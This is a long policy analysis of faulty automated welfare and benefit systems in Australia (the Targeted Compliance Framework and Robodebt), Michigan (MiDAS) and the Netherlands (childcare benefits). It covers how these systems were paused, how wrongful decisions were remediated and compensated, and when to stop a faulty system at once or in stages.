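Until 2022, the law required Services Australia to penalise anyone who persistently missed obligations without a reasonable excuse, and the software was consistent with that law. An officer spoke to the person and recorded whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they didn't, the computer cancelled the payment.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment took effect that replaced "must" with "may". Officers now also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. It might not be if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. DEWR and Services Australia did not change the software or procedures. The computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no excuse, and nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate. The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful.

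DEWR had believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" while DEWR was drafting the bill, but accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would need to change. As in Michigan, the people changing one part of a system did not realise what depended on it. DEWR's routine tests were unlikely to catch the mistake because they compared the software with its business rules, which had not changed.

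### Ten months to the first pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter warned it that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024 it paused cancellations for persistent failures, without announcing the pause. By then 964 people had lost their payments in 985 decisions.

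The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act. The 985 decisions average about 37 a month. At that rate, the department made between 110 and 150 more cancellations after receiving the draft, and about 360 after the first warning.

These people could hardly afford the loss, because the usual payment was below the estimated poverty line of $978 a fortnight for a single adult. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the subject, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), found that 46 per cent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up 16 per cent of the people using the providers' services. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

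### An incomplete stop

The July pause covered cancellations for persistent failures but not those made under a separate provision for failing to reconnect within four weeks. After the pause had begun, the software wrongly cancelled the payments of a further 45 people under that provision. This was an incomplete stop, meaning a withdrawal that leaves the system another way to reach the same harmful result.

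In September 2024, DEWR found a separate fault in these cancellations while it was changing the software. Since December 2020, the computer had counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, so people had two days too few to reconnect. The department paused the cancellations on 24 September, 12 weeks after the first pause.

The 45 people are probably a small share of those the first pause left exposed. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) reported more than 80,000 cancellations under the reconnection rules in a single year before the pause. At that rate, there would have been about 18,000 in the 12 weeks. Many of those people may have missed the deadline by much more than two days or no longer wanted the benefit, so this is not an estimate of wrongful cancellations.

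DEWR paused other penalties as its reviews continued. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) said the failures behind the March 2025 pauses affected more than 10,000 people.

| Penalty | Paused | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
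| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Suspension for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Paused, expected back in early 2027 |
| Suspension for missing an obligation | Never | In force throughout |

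Even after July 2025, people could lose a benefit under rules outside this list. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose claim Services Australia granted on 21 July 2025. The agency cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed to a Job Plan (a list of tasks) within 28 days of an interview.

The pause was also fragile. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it was holding back the cancellations manually, and in October 2025 it was still strengthening its checks that the pauses were working. People whose payments were cancelled for not reconnecting can seek compensation for cancellations up to 31 December 2025, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks*. That date is 15 months after the department paused these decisions, which suggests that some payments may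 have been cancelled despite the pause, though DEWR may only be being cautious.

Staff and job-seekers did not always know about the pause. In February 2025, seven months after it began, Services Australia sent a letter warning that the next failure might lead to cancellation. DEWR did not revise its guidelines for providers until June. A pause protects people less if they don't know about it, because someone who believes the penalty still applies may skip a medical appointment to avoid it.

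DEWR had defined its first pause by a section of an Act. It could instead have defined it by a result, such as nobody losing a benefit over a missed obligation during the review. Staff could then have checked a daily list of ended payments to see why each had ended, and would probably have found the 45 cancellations within days.

### Suspensions continued

The department chose to leave ordinary suspensions running. In February 2025 its secretary, Natalie James, admitted to serious concerns about the software but told senators, "I can't not make decisions that the Act requires me to make" (InnovationAus' *Govt's employment tech raises legal doubts*). This is a reasonable argument against closing the whole framework on suspicion alone. It is weaker for penalties that an official "may" impose, although permanently refusing to use a power Parliament had granted would also be hard to defend.

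ACOSS (2025) counted one million suspensions in the year to December 2025. Most were short. According to DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025), 90 per cent of people who reconnect do so before their payment is due. If that rate held for all one million suspensions, about 100,000 would still have delayed a payment.

The Antipoverty Centre argued in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* that pausing cancellations alone could leave people suspended indefinitely, which might hurt them as much as a cancellation. The pause did help people who were able to reconnect, because they did not have to apply again. But it made little difference to someone in hospital or without a phone, who received nothing in either case.

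Many suspensions in the Penalty Zone were based on failures that providers should not have reported. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures reported in the zone and rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job-seeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement. Because suspension in the zone is immediate, these people's payments stopped before an official heard their explanation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended giving job-seekers in the zone the same five days as everyone else.

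### A repair that created a new error

While the lawyers were considering the cancellations, DEWR was fixing faults in its software. Two of these had kept people too long in the Penalty Zone, where any further failure could cost them money. The department's IT staff noticed one in April 2020, but misjudged it because obligations were on hold during the pandemic. In July 2023 DEWR found that people had been losing money, and released fixes in August and September. The two faults affected 1,165 people.

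The repair introduced another fault, which kept people in the Penalty Zone even after DEWR removed a demerit that had helped to put them there. The department discovered this in February 2024 and fixed it in April, by which time it had wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In May it found a further fault, dating from 2018, that had put 88 people in the zone too early.

DEWR repaid a total of $1.2 million to about 1,280 of the 1,326 people affected. InnovationAus reported that ten of those affected had died after receiving wrongful penalties, though this does not show that the penalties contributed to their deaths. When it made the first repair, the department had also added a limit that releases everyone from the Penalty Zone after 91 days. This is a good safeguard against undiscovered faults, but people can still be wrongly penalised during those 91 days.

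The consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the whole system in June 2025. Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. Some of the harm had come from old design flaws, and some from unexpected effects of repeated changes. Deloitte later had to correct several footnotes and references, but its main finding fits what had happened with the repairs. DEWR has since limited changes to essential ones and said it would test them thoroughly before use.

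### Compensation

The department reviewed the 985 cancellations one by one. By 1 December 2025 it had repaid 604 people about $873,000, an average of $1,445, which is roughly the four weeks of benefits a person loses in a cancellation. It repaid only those people whose payments it judged would have continued if an officer had properly considered their circumstances.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach neither fair nor reasonable. All 964 people had lost money through an unlawful decision, even if a lawful decision might have had the same result for some of them. People DEWR turned down had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier. People with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing, had to make a second claim. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

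The reconnection cancellations are a much larger task. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000. In October 2026 DEWR planned to begin sending invitations in batches to the people its records suggest are most likely to qualify for compensation. Anyone else can apply without an invitation. DEWR therefore does not have to examine every old case, but people still have to make a claim, and those with unstable housing may be hard to reach.

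### The restart

In August 2025 the Ombudsman recommended that cancellations for persistent failures remain paused until DEWR had corrected the errors and had lawful policies, processes and systems in place. In October the department promised not to resume any reduction or cancellation until it could clearly show that the process was lawful (DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*). The government then set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

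In August 2026 the department's new secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two elements would return on 26 October if they passed system tests and other checks. DEWR had to correct the software, improve the guidance for decision-makers and add safeguards. For the reconnection rule, it corrected the dates and made sure the software sent the required notices. The new notices explain what the person must do, by when, and how to ask for a review. Both elements resumed as planned.

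The penalties still on hold need more work. Duggan said they would return only with safeguards, including human involvement in key decisions. A programmer can correct a date calculation, but considering someone's circumstances requires trained officers and a process that gives them the relevant facts. DEWR writes that a payment "may" be cancelled when someone fails to reconnect. If that word gives officials the same discretion as the 2022 amendment, correct dates alone will not make an automatic cancellation lawful.

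The secretary had the authority to restart, but first had to be satisfied that the tests had succeeded. Confirmation from an outside reviewer would be more convincing, because the department believed in 2022 that its software needed no changes.

On 26 October, the secretary had still not issued the Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for technology in employment services that the 2022 Act also required. The framework has to cover natural justice (such as the right to a fair hearing), human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023 but delayed it after the royal commission into the Robodebt scheme, to keep it consistent with wider government rules on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a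 new draft in September 2026 and, according to its updates page, was still considering the responses when the penalties resumed.

### The dispute over resuming

The government mainly argues that Parliament enacted these penalties and the department has a duty to administer them lawfully. It also says the framework helps connect people with jobs. DEWR points out that, under the reconnection rule, it contacted people up to four times over about four weeks before cancelling a payment. It adds that a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later, and many may therefore have lost nothing.

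The Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026) takes the opposite view of the same group. The party argues that someone who has not replied for four weeks is very likely to be in serious trouble, perhaps in hospital or newly homeless. It also objects that providers have a financial interest in making people attend their own training courses, and says it has heard of providers still threatening people with cancellation.

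Both descriptions could be accurate for different people. If 80 per cent of those behind 80,000 cancellations a year had found work, 16,000 cancellations would still have affected people who had not. Cancellation also achieves little in the cases where DEWR says it does no harm, because a suspended person who has found a job already receives no benefit. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that the threat of cancellation prompts people to resume contact when they otherwise would not.

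Five organisations on the department's advisory group, including ACOSS and Economic Justice Australia, said in October 2026 that the department had left important questions unanswered. They doubted that DEWR and Services Australia could handle the extra phone calls. The objection is serious because someone who cannot get through may be unable to lift a suspension before the four weeks run out.

### What the pause did to attendance and job-finding

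There appears to be no published study of whether people attended fewer appointments or found work more slowly while the penalties were paused. DEWR's figure on employment after three months describes people who did not reconnect, without comparing them with similar people whose payments continued.

The Antipoverty Centre reported that providers issued 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. Attendance may have fallen because cancellations were paused, but providers may equally have become stricter. Cancellations for persistent failures had been paused for a year by then, so the pause does not easily explain a sudden rise.

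DEWR could learn more by comparing people in the Penalty Zone, who were close to cancellation, with people in the Green Zone, for whom the July 2024 pause changed little. If attendance fell only in the Penalty Zone after the pause, the penalty had probably been raising attendance. But the first months would be a poor test because the department had not announced the pause and job-seekers were still receiving warnings. The restart on 26 October 2026 is a better test because DEWR announced it in advance. A useful evaluation would follow people who stop responding for at least three months and record whether they found work, came back or lost their housing.

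## Stopping a system does not undo its decisions

Australia's pause in July 2024 protected people who might have lost their benefit later, but it did not help the 964 people whose payments the department had already cancelled. Remediation, or finding, correcting and compensating for wrong decisions already made, is a separate job from stopping new decisions and usually takes much longer.

An automated decision continues to have effects after the software is switched off because other people and systems have acted on it. Suppose a housing office's software wrongly cancels a family's payment and records a debt. The finance department passes the debt to a collection agency, an employer starts deducting money from the mother's wages, and a fraud marker goes into the family's file. Switching off the software reverses none of this, and the employer will keep deducting money until somebody tells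 it to stop.

The office can tell the employer to stop collecting long before it knows which debts are wrong, because freezing collection is much quicker than reviewing cases. If a debt turns out to be genuine, the office can still collect it later. Michigan took 17 months to freeze collection after it ended its automatic fraud findings.

### Income averaging in Australia

In the Robodebt scheme, the Australian benefits office Centrelink compared the income people had reported with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax figures often covered a whole year. If Centrelink had no evidence of when a person had earned the money, it could spread the total evenly over the period, which is called income averaging.

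Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, says so, and receives a benefit. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income she did not have in those months:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

The office then calculates that it overpaid her for 13 fortnights:

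(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,525

She owes nothing. Averaging earnings works reliably only for people whose earnings are steady, and people who claim benefits for part of a year rarely have steady earnings.

Many people paid these debts. The government took the money from others through debt collectors or out of their tax refunds, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reported that the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Almost A$1 billion remained uncollected, so remediation had to include cancelling debts as well as refunding payments.

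| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Pilot begins |
| November 2019 | Government stops using averaging as the only basis for a debt; first class action begins |
| November 2020 | Government agrees to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million, mainly interest |
| 11 June 2021 | Federal Court approves this settlement |
| 2022 | Claimants receive the A$112 million |
| September 2025 | Government agrees to pay a further A$475 million |
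| 23 June 2026 | Federal Court approves the second settlement |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected period for fixed payments |
| Mid-2028 | Individually assessed payments expected to begin |

The early dates come from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, and from a timeline in The Conversation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the expected payment dates. The first settlement also barred the government from pursuing certain claimants for invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

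#### Why it took so long

The Royal Commission traced how officials set aside doubts about the scheme's legality before the cabinet adopted it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, averaging then continued until 2019 despite several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against it. A tribunal could correct the debt of the person who had appealed, but the government kept using the same method for everybody else.

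The unlawful debts grew by an average of about A$33 million a month. At that rate, stopping two years earlier would have avoided about A$800 million of them. It would also have spared people harm that refunds cannot repair. Two young men whose mothers took part in the class actions had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

The delay also affected the compensation. When claimants settled in 2020, neither they nor their lawyers had seen important evidence that the government later gave to the Royal Commission. The commission also revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Claimants returned to court in 2024, arguing that the first settlement had been too low in light of this evidence, and the government agreed, without admitting liability, to pay again. The New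 Daily put the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let too much fraud through in 2020, but a few years earlier it had wrongly accused people of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for discrepancies in reported earnings, working hours and other information, and could issue fraud findings without human review. It issued findings this way from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

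After a finding, the agency demanded the disputed benefit back with interest and added a penalty of two or four times the amount, so someone with an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. The agency took money from wages and tax refunds. Lawyers for the claimants said many people did not learn of the accusation in time to answer it, because the agency had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer had reason to check.

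#### What the 93 per cent describes

The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93 per cent error rate, comes from a state review of about 22,000 fraud cases that the computer had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). Staff had been involved to some degree in another 28,000 cases, which the state was still reviewing. GovTech described the error rate in those cases as lower but still significant.

Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The review supports a figure of about 20,500 wrong findings, rather than the almost 50,000 that applying 93 per cent to every flagged case would give. The lower figure matches the agency's admission that it had falsely accused at least 20,000 people. The true total was probably higher than 20,500, since some of the cases with staff involvement were also wrong.

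#### Collections after the stop

In August 2015 the agency began having trained staff investigate and decide every fraud case, and kept MiDAS for other work. This partial withdrawal was well chosen, but the agency continued to collect money based on the old findings.

On 11 January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that gave the state until late February to stop all collection from people with fraud findings from the period. The state could resume collection only after staff had reviewed the person's case, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice. This reversed the default, under which people had kept paying unless somebody overturned the finding.

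By December 2016 Michigan had repaid $5.4 million. The fund that received penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million. Some of this money came from people who had committed fraud, so the difference between the fund and the repayments does not measure how much the state owed. But legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget, and a state should not spend penalties it may have to refund.

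A class action that began in 2015 ended in January 2024, when a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The average was roughly $6,700 each before any costs, on top of earlier refunds. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes people who lost homes or went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks, harm that refunding the original debt does not undo.

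### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority, which also ran childcare benefits, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded back large sums over small errors. Software was only part of the cause. Many of the parents fell deep into debt.

The authority built a risk-classification model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. According to a report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, the model selected which new applications and changes to existing ones staff should examine by hand. It did not decide that a parent had committed fraud or order anyone to repay. Staff, strict rules and separate group investigations caused much of the harm, though the model affected who came under suspicion. In July 2020 the Dutch privacy regulator criticised the model's use of applicants' nationality.

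The authority had already stopped using the model in November 2019, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette. Objections and complaints were piling up, and managers wanted the staff who examined the selected cases to handle them instead. Managers ended the model's use permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet the requirements of European privacy law.

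Switching the model off could prevent some unfair checks in future, but parents who had repaid tens of thousands of euros still needed the money back. A new government body, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen, took on the job of returning it.

#### A growing compensation scheme

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) gives the scheme's progress up to the end of 2025. The last column includes about 9,000 people who withdrew from the full assessment.

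| Date | Parents who had applied | Full assessments closed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 |
| 30 December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 |
| 31 December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 |
| 31 December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 |

The scheme recognised 43,753 of these parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average award by the end of 2025 was about €40,400. The formula includes €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, up to the date of the decision, so a slow assessment can increase what the government owes. The government had also paid more than €59 million in penalties for missing legal deadlines.

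The ministry gradually added other groups. Children of affected parents can receive up to €10,000, depending on their age, and certain former partners receive €10,000. Bereaved relatives and some people whom the authority had treated unfairly over other benefits can also receive payments. The government has written off about €1.06 billion in debts to public bodies.

In February 2026 the budget for the whole operation was €11.3 billion. By October it was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The main awards to parents come to about €1.8 billion, less than a sixth of the budget. The rest includes debt relief, help from municipalities, the other groups, claims for further losses and administration. The government has not yet spent all of it. The body that handles the claims had 1,889 full-time posts filled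 at the end of 2025.

#### What remained in late 2026

The first assessments are nearly finished, but two slower jobs remain. One is handling objections. Parents and others had filed 19,903 by the end of 2025, and the government had closed 11,200, leaving about 8,700. In the last four months of the year, it closed 1,839 while 1,788 new ones arrived. At those rates, the earlier backlog formula gives a clearing time of more than 50 years, but the true time should be much shorter because few assessments remain for people to object to. If no more objections arrived, the same staff could finish in about 19 months.

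The other job is to compensate parents for losses beyond the main award, such as a lost home, a lost job or damaged health. Much of this goes through a foundation, SGH. The ministry had planned for 14,000 agreements there in 2025, but SGH completed just over 1,300. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 SGH was closing about 300 claims a month and needed to close at least 675. At the current rate, SGH would complete about 4,500 agreements from October 2026 to the end of 2027, compared with just over 10,000 at the required rate. Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cite a press report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH began work on their claims.

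Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, wants to make every eligible parent a final offer by the end of 2027. In October 2026 she told parliament that both jobs were putting this target under pressure, in a letter that 1848.nl reproduced as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

The scheme may also have to grow again. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). More than 115,000 children had received payments by the end of 2025. If other courts follow this ruling, some of these children could claim more than the standard amount, six years after the authority gave up the model.

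### Case-by-case review or bulk repair

In a case-by-case review, an official reopens each decision and works out what it should have been. In a bulk repair, the deployer gives the same correction to everyone who meets a simple condition, such as having a debt based on averaging, and can automate most of the process.

The second Robodebt settlement offers both fixed payments and individual assessments. Under the proposal that went to the court, people from whom the government had wrongly collected money could choose a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750. Those who had received a demand but paid nothing could get A$350 to A$1,000 if they had evidence of some other loss. Claimants could instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and up to A$50,000 for personal injury, which requires medical evidence. The first individually assessed payments should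 arrive more than a year after the last fixed payments.

Bulk repair can be fast when the deployer already knows whom to help. After the Medicaid renewal error in 2023, US states restored coverage to hundreds of thousands of people in about four months. The comparison makes bulk repair look slightly better than it is, because restoring insurance is simpler than valuing a lost home.

#### Who has to do the work

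Even a fixed Robodebt payment required people to register. About 125,000 did so, out of an estimated 450,000 people affected by the scheme. Some of the others had no valid claim, and some may have thought the sum too small to claim. But Services Australia had sent notices to the eligible people, so it already knew who most of them were and could perhaps have paid them a basic amount without waiting for a form. The settlement also allows up to A$60 million for administration. Divided among the registered claimants, that is up to A$480 each, more than the smallest proposed payment.

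The Netherlands avoids this burden in one part of its scheme by identifying people whom the authority wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence over rent, healthcare and child benefits, and compensating them without an application. About 4,800 had received money by the end of 2025. Parents do have to apply for compensation for extra losses. For these claims, the government has moved towards standard amounts and kept individual calculations for complicated cases, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. Fixed deadlines can still exclude people. Another 286 parents applied in the two months after the deadline for these claims, and officials have to decide whether each had an acceptable excuse.

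#### Accuracy

A quick check can miss people. The Dutch scheme began with a short first test. About 14,740 parents who did not pass it were later recognised as victims in the full assessment, when officials had more information and heard the parents' own accounts. These parents make up about a third of all recognised victims, and they would have received nothing if the government had stopped after the first test.

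A standard payment can also be the wrong size. About 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly €30,000 after the full assessment, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). For many of them, the formula presumably gave less than €30,000, so the government paid more than its own estimate of their loss. For others, €30,000 was far too little. Of the 1,411 agreements SGH reached after its pilot phase, 926 gave parents more than €60,000 on top of their main award. These parents are not typical, since people with large losses are the most likely to apply.

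Case-by-case review also produces mistakes. In the Dutch scheme, 37 per cent of formal decisions on objections went at least partly in the objector's favour. People who object are more likely to have a good case, but the share is still too high to treat the original assessments as a reliable standard.

The choice between cancelling past decisions and reviewing them should depend mainly on how often the original system was wrong. Suppose that each of Michigan's fraud findings involved $3,000 and that a review cost $200. Of the 22,000 computer-only findings, 7 per cent were right, so cancelling them all would write off about $4.6 million in correct debts, while reviewing them would cost $4.4 million. For nearly the same cost, cancellation would clear some 20,500 innocent people at once. If 40 per cent of the 28,000 other findings were wrong, cancelling them all would write off about $50 million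 in correct debts, while reviewing them would cost $5.6 million. The agency would do better to review those cases and freeze collection in the meantime.

The agency could estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 cases instead of reopening every one. Staff could finish that review in a few weeks.

#### Records

| | Bulk repair | Case-by-case review |
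|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did the faulty method affect this decision? | What should the decision have been? |
| Records about the decision | Method, software version, date | All the evidence, including letters and notes of phone calls |
| Records about the money | Amounts demanded, collected and already refunded | The same, plus proof of further losses |
| Records about the person | Current address and bank details | The same, plus the person's own account |

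Bulk repair needs fewer records, but the deployer must have recorded which method produced each decision. Robodebt's debts were hard to sort this way because some were based entirely on averaging, others only partly, and officials had later recalculated some using better evidence. The settlement therefore sorts people into several categories. The Dutch tax authority had similar trouble working out why people were on its fraud register.

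Michigan's agency lost some of the evidence on old claims when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Some of the data became corrupted or disappeared, and even the old system could not reproduce it. MiDAS also could not read documents that claimants had faxed, because these went into a separate archive. The agency accused one man of fraud even though he had told it that he had quit his job. A judge threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a glitch in MiDAS, but the automatic findings continued for another 15 months.

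Lost records made appeals harder too. In May 2015 a supervising judge sent an appeal back to the agency because nobody could re-create the original decision from the previous computer system. An agency that has lost the evidence for a debt should cancel the debt, since the claimant had no reason to keep a copy for years.

Keeping every record creates other problems. Dutch officials used to offer parents a "personal file" with nearly every document about all their benefits. These files took so long to assemble that most requests remained pending. From the summer of 2025, staff phoned the parents concerned. Most said they needed no further information, while about a third wanted a shorter file on the matters under review. Even the shorter files took a lot of work, and staff blacked out private information in 13,547 files that year.

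In November 2020, four months after the Dutch risk model was permanently shut down, thirteen employees (nine analysts and four administrators or developers) could still open the data behind it, according to another document published by the Eerste Kamer. Investigators may need such data for years, but an agency should review and limit who can open it when it switches the system off.

It also has to keep track of the records it holds. In spring 2026 the Dutch finance ministry rediscovered a store of tens of millions of documents about the affair, according to Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026). The ministry had not shared the sensitive material in it with the parliamentary inquiry. Palmen has said that officials use the official systems to decide who was a victim, and that parents should be told if an independent investigation finds anything relevant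 to them. Almost all the parents had already received a decision by then.

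## Stop at once or in stages

Each week that a faulty system keeps running adds to the decisions somebody will later have to correct. Even so, a deployer that discovers a fault may want to leave the system on until it has something to put in its place. The imagined housing office could defend this as follows:

1. Switching the software off today would harm people who rely on it.
2. The harm would be smaller if the office first trained officers to take over.
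3. The office should therefore keep the software running until the officers are ready.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The argument leaves out the harm the software does while it runs and how long the preparation will take. It also assumes that the office will prepare and that the software must be either entirely on or entirely off.

### Comparing the weekly harm

Let *a* be the weekly harm while the system runs, *b* the weekly harm if it is off and nobody has prepared, and *c* the weekly harm once a fallback is ready. Preparation takes Tw weeks if the system is running and Ts weeks if it is stopped. An office that waits does harm *a* for Tw weeks, while an office that stops at once does harm *b* for Ts weeks. After that the weekly harm is *c* in both cases, so only the harm above *c* matters to the choice. Stopping at once does less harm when:

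(b − c) × Ts < (a − c) × Tw

Suppose the housing office measures harm in household-weeks, each meaning one household goes one week without money it is due. It counts a week's rent paid to a fraudster as equally bad. The preparation takes 12 weeks with the software running but eight with it stopped, because the managers then treat the work as urgent. The other numbers, also invented, differ greatly between the part of the software that cancels payments and the part that approves applications.

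| | Cancelling payments | Approving applications |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly harm while running (a) | 50 | 20 |
| Weekly harm if off, unprepared (b) | 10 | 300 |
| Weekly harm with a fallback (c) | 5 | 10 |
| Extra harm from stopping at once, (b − c) × Ts | 40 | 2,320 |
| Extra harm from waiting, (a − c) × Tw | 540 | 120 |
| Less harmful choice | Stop at once | Keep running for 12 weeks |

Over the 12 weeks, stopping both parts would do 2,540 household-weeks of harm and keeping both would do 840. Stopping only the cancellations would do 340. If the office could only switch the whole system on or off, keeping it on would do less harm, but the system would go on cancelling payments unlawfully. Being able to switch off the cancellations separately prevents 500 household-weeks of harm compared with keeping both.

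The answer for approvals is fairly secure, because stopping at once would be better only if the preparation took more than 232 weeks. But if the software wrongly refused 100 households a week instead of 20, that threshold would fall to 26 weeks.

The formula treats each weekly harm as constant, which is unrealistic. When approvals stop, a backlog builds up, and when fraud checks stop, criminals may notice and send in more claims. An office should therefore average each weekly harm over the whole stop and include the time needed to clear the backlog.

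### How courts delay a ruling

Judges face a similar choice when they find that the rules behind a service are unlawful. Germany's constitutional court normally declares an unconstitutional law void from the start. It can instead issue a continued-application order, which keeps the law in force temporarily, usually with a deadline for replacing it. *Nichtumsetzung eines Regelungsauftrags des Bundesverfassungsgerichts durch den Gesetzgeber* (2018), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives two main grounds for such an order. The first is that striking down the law might create a situation that violates the constitution even more. The second is that the legislature might have several ways to correct the fault, and the court does not want to choose for it.

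In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on two nearly identical state laws that let the police link their databases and search them with analysis software. Both were unconstitutional because they allowed these searches for crime prevention without requiring an identifiable danger. The police in Hesse used their power thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's police had never used theirs, according to *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately but let Hesse's continue until the state replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

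In the meantime, the court restricted what the police in Hesse could do under the law. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, endangering lives or the security of the state. They had to justify each search in writing and exclude data from sources such as phone surveillance and undercover investigators. Restrictions like these reduce the harm *a* during the preparation, and a deployer could impose similar ones on itself.

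The court had a sensible reason to treat the two states differently, since Hamburg's police could hardly have depended on software they had never used. But frequent use is weak evidence of dependence. The court accepted that the legislature could consider the power important for police work in Hesse, though its summary contains no estimate of the crimes officers would have failed to prevent without it.

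A quashing order cancels an unlawful decision, normally with immediate effect. Since 2022, English judges have had an explicit power to suspend the order until a set date and attach conditions. Doughty Street Chambers' *Suspended quashing orders and rolling judicial review* lists what the judge must consider, including the nature of the fault, any damage to good administration, and the interests of people who would benefit from the quashing and of those who have relied on the decision.

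The first use of the power appears to be a 2023 case about unaccompanied children who arrive in Kent by small boat and seek asylum. Kent County Council had to look after all of them, but it had agreed with the Home Office to limit how many it took. The Home Office put the others in hotels, outside the care system, and arranged for other councils to take them. A judge found that the limit, the routine use of hotels and the way the Home Office arranged transfers were all unlawful. All the parties agreed that stopping the transfers immediately would be counterproductive, because the children in the hotels would have had nowhere to go. The judge suspended the orders under strict conditions, but only for three weeks, because a longer delay "would fail to meet the urgency of the situation".

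### Whether public bodies use the time

The argument for delay assumes that the deployer will spend the extra weeks preparing. But preparing is less urgent for the deployer while the system is running, because the service appears to work and the people the system harms may have little influence. Australia's employment department first paused its system ten months after its first legal warning.

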